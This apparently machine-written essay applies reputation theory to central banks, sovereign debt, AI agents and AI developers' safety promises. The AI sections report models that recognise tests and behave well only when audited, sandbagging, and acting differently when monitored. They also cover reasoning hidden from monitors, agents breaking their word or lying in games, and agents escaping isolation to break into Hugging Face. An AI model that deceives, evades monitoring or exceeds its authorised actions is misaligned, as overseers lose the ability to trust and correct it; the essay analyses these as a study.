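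King and Lu (2025), in *Evolving Reputation for Commitment*, use forecasts from late 1968 onwards to estimate how strongly people believed the policymaker was committed. This reputation declined through the 1970s, was close to zero by the end of 1980, and then recovered gradually. In their model, people see inflation only with noise, so one year of high inflation does not prove that the policymaker is uncommitted. A policymaker who cannot commit but has a good reputation also has little reason to inflate much, because people expect low inflation. Such a policymaker is therefore hard to distinguish from a committed one, and can take years to lose its reputation.

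A committed policymaker with a low reputation has reason to act more drastically, so that people learn faster that it is committed. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) shows that the speed of learning is proportional to the square of the gap between the inflation rates the two types would deliver. People learn 16 times as fast when the gap is four percentage points as when it is one. King and Lu calculate that a committed policymaker who ignored this effect would have taken much longer to bring inflation down than the Federal Reserve did under Paul Volcker after 1981.

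The inflation rates implied by King and Lu's estimates closely follow actual inflation, although they did not use actual inflation to estimate reputation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the forecasts they did use also rose and fell with inflation. Other economists argue that the same forecast errors arose because people used a wrong model of the economy, or that the inflation itself arose because policymakers did. King and Lu's account also predicts that long-term forecasts react more strongly to inflation surprises at some levels of reputation than at others, and the forecasts did vary as predicted, which counts in its favour.

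### Independence, targets and political pressure

Governments have tried to make such costly proofs unnecessary by giving central banks independence and a public inflation target. Britain gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997, and Sweden adopted a target in the 1990s, but the Federal Reserve had no formal target until 2012. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), a comparison of the three found that the Fed's informal approach had anchored long-run expectations less firmly. Three countries are a small sample, and differences other than their monetary laws may have affected the result.

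A central bank's independence matters in the theory because it affects how often the bank's type can change. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the government replaces the bank's governors, and that half of all new boards would inflate to 10 per cent at once. This risk adds 0.1 percentage points to expected inflation, even if the bank has a perfect record. If the government could dismiss governors at will and people put the chance of replacement at 40 per cent, the risk would add two points. The present governors could do nothing about this, because the doubt concerns their successors.

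Political pressure can have a similar effect without any dismissals. Drechsel (2024), in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, collected records of personal contacts between American presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. He used President Nixon's pressure on the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to work out which contacts amounted to pressure. Pressure for lower interest rates raised prices strongly and for a long time, did not raise output, and moved inflation expectations more than an ordinary loosening of policy does. These results depend heavily on the episode with Nixon and Burns.

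A central bank's reputation can weaken even while long-run inflation expectations stay stable. In *Reassessing Central Bank Reputation*, Caravello, Carrasco and Martínez-Bruera (2025) study a bank whose long-run target people trust, but they are unsure how hard it will fight inflation after a shock, such as a jump in energy prices. If they think it will fight hard, the shock has less effect on their short-run expectations, and stabilising inflation does less harm to the economy. The bank should therefore respond more aggressively than it would if it ignored its reputation. Anyone assessing a bank under political pressure should look at short-run expectations after a price shock as well as the ten-year forecast.

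Some doubts about a central bank may never go away. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* describes a bank that overshoots its target either because it tolerates the excess or because of honest drift. Only the sum of the two affects inflation, so no amount of data can separate them.

### Why a government would repay foreign lenders

A government that borrows abroad faces a similar temptation to break its promise to repay once it has the money. Lenders usually can't seize much of its assets. Eaton and Gersovitz argued in *Debt with Potential Repudiation* (1981) that such a government repays because it will want to borrow again.

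A country whose income alternates between 110 in good years and 90 in bad ones can borrow 10 in each bad year and repay 10.5 in the next good year, leaving it 100 to spend in bad years and 99.5 in good ones. If a default shut it out of credit forever, it would have 110 to spend in the year it defaulted but only 90 the next year, when it needed the money more. If it is patient enough, it repays. The more its income varies, the more it would be hurt by losing access to credit, so the more lenders can safely offer.

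Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, pointed out that a country that borrows in bad years and repays in good ones could default and save instead. In a good year it refuses to repay, deposits 10 abroad and spends 100. In the following bad year it withdraws 10.5 and spends 100.5. By repeating this, it spends 0.5 more every year than it would by borrowing and repaying. Lenders foresee the default and make no loan. If bad years come unpredictably, a deposit may not be enough, but the country can do the same with insurance paid for in advance. Bulow and Rogoff conclude that the loss of future credit cannot by itself support lending.

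Their argument assumes that a defaulter can save abroad at the same interest rate, out of its old creditors' reach, and that the only penalty for default is losing access to credit. Cole and Kehoe (1998), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, question the second assumption. If trading partners or its own workers believe that a government is the same type when it deals with them as when it deals with lenders, it may also lose their trust by defaulting. In the example, any lasting loss of more than 0.5 a year would make it repay. But a foreign manufacturer may reasonably think that a government which cheats bondholders would still honour a contract that brings jobs.

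*Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2021) models lenders who are unsure of the government's type. Unseen by lenders, the government switches between a commitment type, which never defaults, and a normal type, which can default at any time. The normal type borrows exactly as the commitment type would and reveals itself only by defaulting. Lenders can lend even if some governments have no reason to repay, because they can charge for the risk. If the safe rate is 5 per cent and lenders see a 5 per cent chance of losing everything within the year, they need to charge about 10.5 per cent to break even.

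This also explains why countries that default can borrow again. After a default, lenders know that the country was a normal type, but its type may since have changed. At first the country can borrow only a little, at high interest. As years pass without another default, its interest rate falls and its debt grows.

### What investors learn from defaults

In *Reputation and International Cooperation*, Tomz (2007) examined lending over three centuries and found that investors judged borrowers by type. He distinguishes "lemons", which default even in good times, "fair-weather" payers, which default only in bad times, and "stalwarts", which pay in both. New borrowers paid higher interest than established ones, but the difference shrank as the new borrowers built a record of payment.

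Repaying in a boom shows only that a government is not a "lemon", the type that defaults even in good times. Argentina's national government gave much stronger evidence of its reliability by paying its foreign bondholders through the Depression of the 1930s, when most of Latin America defaulted. A default in a deep slump should also damage a government's reputation less than one in a boom. Bad economic conditions don't explain every default, however. Tomz and Wright (2007), in *Do Countries Default in "Bad Times"?*, found that only about three-fifths of defaults since 1820 began when the country's output was below its trend.

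Many earlier studies had found that a default hardly affected later borrowing costs, which suggested that lenders soon forget. Cruces and Trebesch (2013), in *Sovereign Defaults*, suspected that these studies had mixed mild defaults with severe ones. They calculated creditors' losses in 180 debt restructurings by 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. The average loss was 37 per cent, but losses varied widely. After restructuring, countries that had imposed larger losses paid higher interest and stayed out of the bond market for longer. Weaker economies, rather than worse reputations, may explain part of this, since a country in deep trouble both imposes larger losses and is a riskier borrower later. Cruces and Trebesch allow for measurable differences of this kind, but some can't be measured.

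### What the law adds

Courts can give a government a reason to repay even if it doesn't care about its reputation. Argentina wanted to keep paying the creditors who had accepted its restructured bonds. In 2012 an American court, which could not seize the money directly, barred those payments unless Argentina also paid in full the holdouts who had refused the bonds. Argentina missed payments in 2014 and settled with most of the holdouts in 2016.

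A payment made under a court order is weak evidence of a government's type. If a lender's next loan will fall under the government's own law, which the government can rewrite, the lender should give more weight to debts the government repaid when no court could have forced it to.

A law that protects a central bank can be useful even if the government can repeal it. The British Parliament could end the Bank of England's independence by an ordinary Act, while changing the European Central Bank's statute in the treaties requires the agreement of every member state. But even an ordinary Act takes time and happens in public. Workers and firms would see it coming and raise their wages and prices first, so the government would get the inflation without most of the extra jobs. People who had already bought the government's long-term bonds could not adjust in the same way, so they have more reason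 to care how hard the law is to change.

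## Measuring track records among AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that acts on someone's behalf. It may negotiate a contract, write and run code, or sell goods. People and other agents judge it by its record, as lenders judge a government, but they first have to decide whose record it is.

| Term | For a firm | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Player | The owner or the company | A model, one version of it, a running copy or an account |
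| Type | Its costs, or the rule its owner follows | The disposition that training has given it |
| Prior (μ) | What people know about similar firms | Published tests and the conduct of other copies |
| Record | Past sales and reviews | Logs, ratings or its partners' memory |

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses "snapshot" for a dated release of a model. A test result belongs to a snapshot, but a marketplace rating usually belongs to an account, whose operator can switch to another snapshot or change the agent's instructions. Anyone who uses the rating to predict how the agent will behave on the next job therefore needs a reason to think that its disposition is still the same.

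### Where the theory fits AI agents well

Game-theoretic models of people or firms need a reason why a player would follow one rule whatever happens. A reason is easier to give for a snapshot of an AI model, because its parameters, the numbers set in training, stay the same from one job to the next. If training has produced an AI model that cooperates in all circumstances, that model is literally a commitment type.

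In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 kinds of game, most of which lasted ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57 per cent of the time in the last round, when their choices could no longer affect later play. The usual figure for people is 10 to 20 per cent. Affonso notes that these models may value cooperation or may not reason backwards from the end.

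Copies of a snapshot can also share one record. If a worker does one job a day and makes a serious mistake in one job out of 1,000, an employer will wait an average of nearly three years to see one. A thousand copies of a model with the same fault, each doing one job a day, will together make such a mistake about once a day. A new customer can therefore learn a great deal from other customers' experience.

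A track record shared by all copies of a model does not necessarily give each copy a reason to behave well. A copy that handles one job and keeps no memory has no later payoffs to protect, unless its training or instructions give it a goal that extends beyond the job. The developer loses customers when copies misbehave, so the shared record may work mainly by giving the developer a reason to train the next model to behave better.

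### What unseen new versions do to a long record

Suppose that a reliable version of an AI agent does every job properly, an unreliable version does half of its jobs properly, and each new version is equally likely to be either. In each period there is a 10 per cent chance that the provider replaces the agent with a new version under the same name without telling anyone.

If an observer's belief that the current version is reliable is p, a good job raises it to 2p ÷ (1 + p). She must then allow for a new release before the next job, so her belief becomes

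0.9 × 2p ÷ (1 + p) + 0.05.

| Good jobs in a row | Belief that the next job goes to a reliable version, if versions never change | The same belief with a 10% chance of a new version | Chance that the next job goes wrong, if versions never change | The same chance with a 10% chance of a new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 67% | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| 5 | 97% | 88% | 1.5% | 5.8% |
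| 10 | 99.9% | 90.5% | 0.05% | 4.8% |
| 50 | Above 99.9% | 90.5% | Below 0.01% | 4.7% |

If the observer can't see when new versions are released, the observer's belief that the agent is reliable never rises above 90.5 per cent, and 50 good jobs raise it hardly more than ten do. After ten good jobs, the observer should still expect about one failure in 21 jobs, compared with one in 2,000 if versions never changed.

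Announcing new versions would help her. If she knew that the same version had done all ten of those jobs, she could be 99.9 per cent sure of it. If she knew that a new version had just arrived, her confidence would return to 50 per cent and she could check the next few jobs closely.

The example assumes that a new version's quality is unrelated to the old one's. If nine in ten successors to a reliable version were also reliable, the ceiling would rise from 90.5 to 98 per cent. Affonso's results suggest that new versions resemble their predecessors more at some providers than at others. Anthropic's four frontier models all cooperated between 69 and 72 per cent of the time. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 per cent.

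### Changed instructions and new names

An agent's conduct can change with its instructions even when the model version stays the same. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four models write product listings as competing merchants, and tried six ways of telling them to be honest. When the instructions also pressed the merchants to win sales, between 43 and 93 per cent of the features they added were false, depending on the model and the wording. A track record therefore describes a model together with its instructions, and an operator can rewrite them quickly.

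An agent's good record in one kind of task is weak evidence of how it will behave in another. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let agents announce what they would do before they acted in six different games. Depending on the game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke its word between 0 and 62 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 between 15 and 97 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick between 10 and 99 per cent.

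An operator whose agent has a bad record can also open a new account at almost no cost. Suppose that 1 per cent of operators are dishonest and each opens 100 accounts, cheating once from each, while every honest operator opens one. About half of all new accounts then belong to dishonest operators, so honest newcomers are under suspicion until they build a good record. Friedman and Resnick described this burden in 2001 for people using pseudonyms on the internet. It is heavier for agents because one operator can run thousands of them at once.

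Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, propose that an authority give each agent a certificate and that the agent sign its records with a private key. They point out that a signature shows where a record came from, but not that it is true. Certificates would also have to be hard to replace, or a cheat could get another. To deal with agents being replaced unnoticed, certificates would need to identify the model version and its instructions as well as the account.

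### When good behavior in a test is weak evidence

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. In reputation terms, audits supply the prior about a model's type, and monitoring and investigations supply its track record.

Observers learn little from an audit if a badly disposed model can recognise it. Suppose that one version in ten would misbehave in real use. Half of these recognise a laboratory's tests and behave well in them, and the other half fail. Passing lowers the chance that a version is bad only from 10 to about 5 per cent, and more tests of the same kind cannot lower it further, because the remaining bad versions pass them all. In signalling terms, these bad types pool with the good ones, since they give up very little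 by behaving well in a test. Observers learn more from how a model behaves in situations it cannot tell apart from ordinary work.

How often this happens in practice is uncertain. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's December 2025 report, explains that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but that AISI had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. A year later, AISI found that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on its findings.

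Records from real use are also only as good as the monitoring behind them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In reputation models, this is the quality of the signal. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated.

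One of these properties is that models write down their reasoning, which monitors can read. 凤凰网 reports that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model tested could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Monitors can learn less from the text when a model can work out more without writing it down.

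Suppose that a monitor flags 5 per cent of good jobs and 60 per cent of bad ones, and that a bad agent does every job badly. Each job without a flag then divides the odds that the agent is bad by 0.95 ÷ 0.4, or about 2.4, and six in a row divide them by more than 100. If the monitor caught only 30 per cent of bad jobs, it would take 16 jobs in a row without a flag to divide the odds by that much. With a 10 per cent chance of a new version each period, a version lasts six periods about 53 per cent of the time, but 16 periods only about 19 per cent. Weaker monitoring and frequent releases therefore worsen each other's effects.

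### Agents that use a record

Strictly defined, a reputation effect requires a player to change its behavior because other players' beliefs about its type affect what it earns. It isn't enough for the others to keep a record and act on it. A direct test would hold the payoffs fixed and vary whether later partners see the record, or how likely they think it is that the player is a commitment type, as Andreoni and Miller did with people. Most experiments with language models have instead studied how agents respond to other players' records.

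Chen measured how much agents pay to check a teammate. Four agents each know the answer to one of four puzzles, and the team escapes if one of them submits all four answers correctly. A wrong submission kills the agent that made it, and if nobody submits, the game eliminates one agent at random. Checking a puzzle costs a coin. Three agents ran on the model under study, and the fourth followed a script that made it reliable or unreliable.

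| Model | Checks per game without memory of earlier games | With memory and a reliable teammate | With memory and a teammate that failed in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The first four models checked a reliable team roughly 60 to 85 per cent less than they would have without a memory. When the teammate failed twice after three good games, Opus's checks rose again from 1.3 to 2.5 per game. Trust took longer to recover than to form. Too little trust was also harmful. In the games with failures, 99 per cent of the deaths among Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents happened because nobody submitted an answer.

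The models did not weigh the record according to Bayes' rule. If a teammate's error rate is fixed, two failures are equally strong evidence whether or not they are consecutive. But Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the puzzle of a teammate that had failed twice in a row, compared with 24 per cent when the two failures were further apart. The possibility that the teammate had been replaced unseen cannot explain this difference either. It would make recent failures count for more, and the later of the two spread-out failures was more recent than the consecutive ones.

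In Chen's experiment, observers used a track record, but the scripted teammate had nothing to gain from their trust. A self-interested partner might exploit a team that had almost stopped checking, and the experiment cannot show whether a language model would do so.

Reading a record correctly and using it well are separate skills. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate 20 deals in succession. Each deal needed four votes, and one agent had secret instructions to prevent agreement. After each negotiation, the agents scored their trust in one another. In the main version of the game, they gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82 to 100 per cent of assessments by the fifth negotiation.

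Knowing who the saboteur was did not by itself produce more deals. In another version, groups running on Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement 45.5 per cent of the time without trust scores and no more often with them. Adding an explanation of how to use the scores raised the rate to as much as 68.5 per cent. Random scores with the same explanation produced no significant improvement, so the information in the scores mattered too. The saboteur's aim came from its instructions, and the study did not test whether being tracked changed its behaviour, so this is again evidence about observers.

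An earlier experiment shows how an agent can use a partner's record against it. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models play 1,224 ten-round games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 also met a scripted player that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, and earned 90 points instead of the 72 it would have earned by forgiving. When told in advance what this player would do, GPT-4 defected from the start. It resumed cooperating only when told that players sometimes make mistakes.

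### Agents that may be building a reputation

Other experiments study the player whose record is at stake. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than 54 per cent in each round up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Affonso compares this to the model by Kreps and colleagues, in which a player cooperates so that its opponent will take it for a tit-for-tat type.

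Gemini 3 Pro could have played this way simply because its opponents retaliated, without anyone doubting its type. The frontier models played only against scripted opponents, once in each combination of game and opponent. With the payoffs Affonso used, a player facing tit-for-tat for ten rounds earns 32 by defecting only in the last round, 30 by always cooperating and 14 by always defecting.

In Shi and colleagues' experiment, some agents became more truthful as they repeated a game. In one game, agents split a restaurant bill, and each gains by ordering an expensive meal. In groups of only Claude Opus 4.6, every agent broke its word in the first round, but only 6 per cent did in the second and 12 to 28 per cent in later rounds. A concern for reputation could explain this, but every group saw its full history, so the experiment has no comparison group whose record was hidden.

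More truthful announcements also did not always mean better conduct. When GPT-5.2 and Claude agents shared a table, they ordered expensive meals in every round. At first they promised cheap ones, but by the fourth round they were truthfully announcing expensive ones. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, although nobody earned any more. Llama agents playing among themselves nearly always broke their word, but they did so by announcing expensive meals and ordering cheap ones, which left them all better off. One can therefore learn little about a partner from how often it kept its promises without also knowing what it promised.

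In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, complaints beyond what an honest seller would attract lowered a merchant's rating, and a lower rating reduced its sales. This penalty alone hardly changed how much the merchants lied, and it worked only when a merchant whose rating had just fallen also received a note reminding it to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider what it had changed. When merchants received the note and kept a lasting memory of it, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Without the memory, merchants went back to lying once their ratings had recovered.

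Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants were honest out of self-interest, but also report that when the note appeared in every round, merchants became honest even where they faced no penalty for lying. The wording of the note may therefore account for much of the effect. The buyers also had no beliefs about a merchant's type, because a formula calculated sales from ratings.

The closest match to the theory is *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), in which copies of GPT-5.1 played 188 games of the hidden-role game Avalon, each with five to ten players. In a five-player game, two players are secretly evil. The players choose teams for a series of missions, and a mission fails if any team member sabotages it. The rules prevent good players from sabotaging missions, which makes them commitment types.

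Agents remembered earlier games, and over 30 later games, the two with the best reputations got 46 per cent more places on teams than the two with the worst. This shows that the agents used each other's records, but not that they used them well. The game assigned roles at random each time and all the agents were copies of the same model, so a player's past games were little help in judging whether it was evil in the current one.

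Within a single game, however, evil players often let early missions succeed and sabotaged later ones. They gave up an early win to look like good players, as a normal type does when it imitates a commitment type. They did this in 9 of the 12 games where the model reasoned at medium or high effort, and in 27 of the 76 other five-player games, where it reasoned at low effort.

If observers expect evil players to let some missions succeed, a successful mission is weaker evidence that its team members are good. Suppose each player has a 60 per cent chance of being good before the first mission. After a successful two-player mission, an outside observer should raise that chance to 77 per cent for each team member if evil players let a mission succeed 36 per cent of the time, but only to 65 per cent if they do so 75 per cent of the time.

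These are small samples from one model, and Ellawela did not vary what the other players could see. If the game kept mission results secret until the end, evil players would gain nothing from letting early missions succeed. If they then sabotaged early missions more often, that would be good evidence that they let those missions succeed in the original game for the sake of their reputation.

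## Judging whether reputation holds AI developers to their safety commitments

An AI agent's behavior depends on what its developer chose to train, test and release, so anyone who relies on agents also has to judge developers' safety promises. Most of these promises are voluntary, and a developer that breaks one mainly risks losing people's trust.

### What developers have promised

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe eight commitments that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, report publicly on safety and protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model. The wording was often vague, and the government set up no way to check compliance.

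At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a partly different group of 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks that define the limits beyond which risks are intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already had such a framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

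In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. That qualifier will make it hard for observers to tell when a company has broken its promise.

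### Who could punish a breach

| Who | What they could do | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buy from another developer | The product may work well even if the developer endangers other people |
| Staff | Resign or report the breach | Contracts may restrict what they can say |
| Investors | Refuse to buy shares | They profit if a risky project succeeds |
| Governments | Fine or sue the developer, or block a model | They may learn of the breach late |
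| Rivals | Drop their own safety promises | This harms the public too |

In the product-choice game, a firm that shirks harms the customer who pays it. But a business can get excellent service from an AI developer that is careless about whether its models help terrorists make biological weapons. Most of the people at risk buy nothing from the developer, so they can't respond by buying from someone else.

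Governments have the most direct power. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 model suspended on national security grounds, within days of its release. But a government can do this whether or not the developer has kept its promises, so this power does not by itself make the promises more credible.

### What the scores measure

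Wang and colleagues divided the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

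A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't describe its defences, perhaps for good security reasons, gets the same score as one that doesn't guard them. High scores also don't show that the promises changed anything. Companies that signed earlier scored higher, perhaps because those already doing the work were more willing to sign.

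The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. They used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six categories. "Existential safety" covers strategy, research and controls for preventing the most extreme harms.

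| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | F |

The leading companies did much better at sharing information than at existential safety. This would make sense if reputation motivated them, since outsiders notice what a company publishes, but publishing may also be easier.

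The grades depend on the reviewers' standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, and quotes Mistral's objection that the index penalises open models, to which users can add their own safety controls. Those standards matter less to the index's main finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

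### Anthropic's new scaling policy

Anthropic changed its promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its capability thresholds were ambiguous in practice. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards on its own. Anthropic also wrote in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

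The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are worse. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, when a promise to delay would be hardest to keep.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. Mowshowitz also objects that the new policy doesn't require the company to do anything before it can release a model. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who thinks Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" and had always paid too little attention to present harms.

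On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, while using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers also accuse the company of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

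The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, whose doubts about theories of company reputation came up earlier, and people who want AI built as fast as possible. They also include the Future of Life Institute's chair and president and one of the index's seven reviewers, so the statement and the index are not fully independent evidence. The two are compatible, since the best of nine companies can still earn only a C+.

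### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI had planned to launch its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October, but confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release it because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests described by Saachi Jain, the company's safety head. One measured whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

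This decision is stronger evidence of OpenAI's type if an ordinary developer would have been unlikely to make it. Suppose observers initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that OpenAI was the type that always holds back a model with such results. If an ordinary developer would do so half the time, the decision raises that chance to 33 per cent. But customers also dislike agents that exceed their instructions and misreport what they did. If an ordinary developer would therefore hold the model back nine times in ten, the chance rises only to 22 per cent. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the delay was also fairly short.

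Outsiders also don't know how many other models did badly in tests before release. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had already criticised OpenAI because its leaders could overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Shelving one model does not show that those leaders would have to make the same choice again.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

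Several nonprofits sued five developers in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI did not discover the break-in until days after it happened. According to the complaint, developers were later reported to be investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of other incidents in which models had acted without human control.

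The Los Angeles Times reported that California filed its own lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". The courts have not yet tested the claims in either lawsuit.

If the nonprofits are right about the timing, customers and governments had little chance of knowing whether OpenAI's agents were under control. The growing number of incidents under investigation suggests that developers' earlier records seemed clean partly because nobody had checked closely.

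### Which types observers can still believe in

A player can build a reputation for being a certain type only if observers already think it might be that type. Before February 2026, observers could think Anthropic might be the type to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic has since said it is not, and the other three leading developers have also weakened their promises.

Anthropic could still be an honest type, which keeps whatever promise is currently in force. It changed its policy openly, before its models reached the levels at which the old promise would have been hardest to keep. But it may publish a new version of the policy on the day it takes effect, and it had issued nine versions by 8 July 2026. People therefore may not be able to use even an honest developer's promise to predict what it will do next year.

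Calls for a pause reveal little about a developer's type. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that everyone can verify. Until that happens, a developer gives nothing up by making the offer, so one with no wish to pause could make it too.

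Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model is better evidence, because the company lost a contract over it. But Anthropic was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so the refusal is weaker evidence of whether it would pause in a race. Compliance with its limits on military use is also hard to check. When reporters asked about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, chief executive Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system.

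### A prize that could end the game

A developer has little reason to protect its reputation if it expects a prize so large that nobody's later opinion will matter. Suppose that breaking a promise would cost a developer one unit of profit in every later year, and that its annual discount factor is 0.95. The table shows the present value of that loss if there is some chance each year that one developer gains a decisive lead and reputations stop mattering.

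| Yearly chance of a decisive lead | Value today of the later losses |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19 |
| 10% | 5.9 |
| 20% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 0.9 |

If breaking the promise also improves the developer's chance of winning, the temptation grows as the threat of lost trust shrinks.

In the chain-store game, a weak monopolist fights early entrants and gives way near the end. A developer would be acting similarly if it kept its easier promises but dropped the more burdensome ones as the potential reward drew nearer. Anthropic reports that it put its first set of stricter safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and before the next set was due, it dropped its promise to pause. But an honest company might also have dropped the promise after learning that it was impractical, so these facts alone don't show which explanation is right.

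### When honest disclosure looks worse than silence

A careful developer looks harder for problems and so has more to report. Suppose it has 10 serious incidents a year and detects 9, while a careless rival has 20 and detects 6. If both report everything they find, the careful developer looks worse. It may be tempted to look less closely or report less, like the honest mechanic who avoids replacing engines.

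Warnings about AI can also damage the reputation of the company that gives them. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, an investor, accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. People who share Sacks's view will take a sincere warning as further evidence for it.

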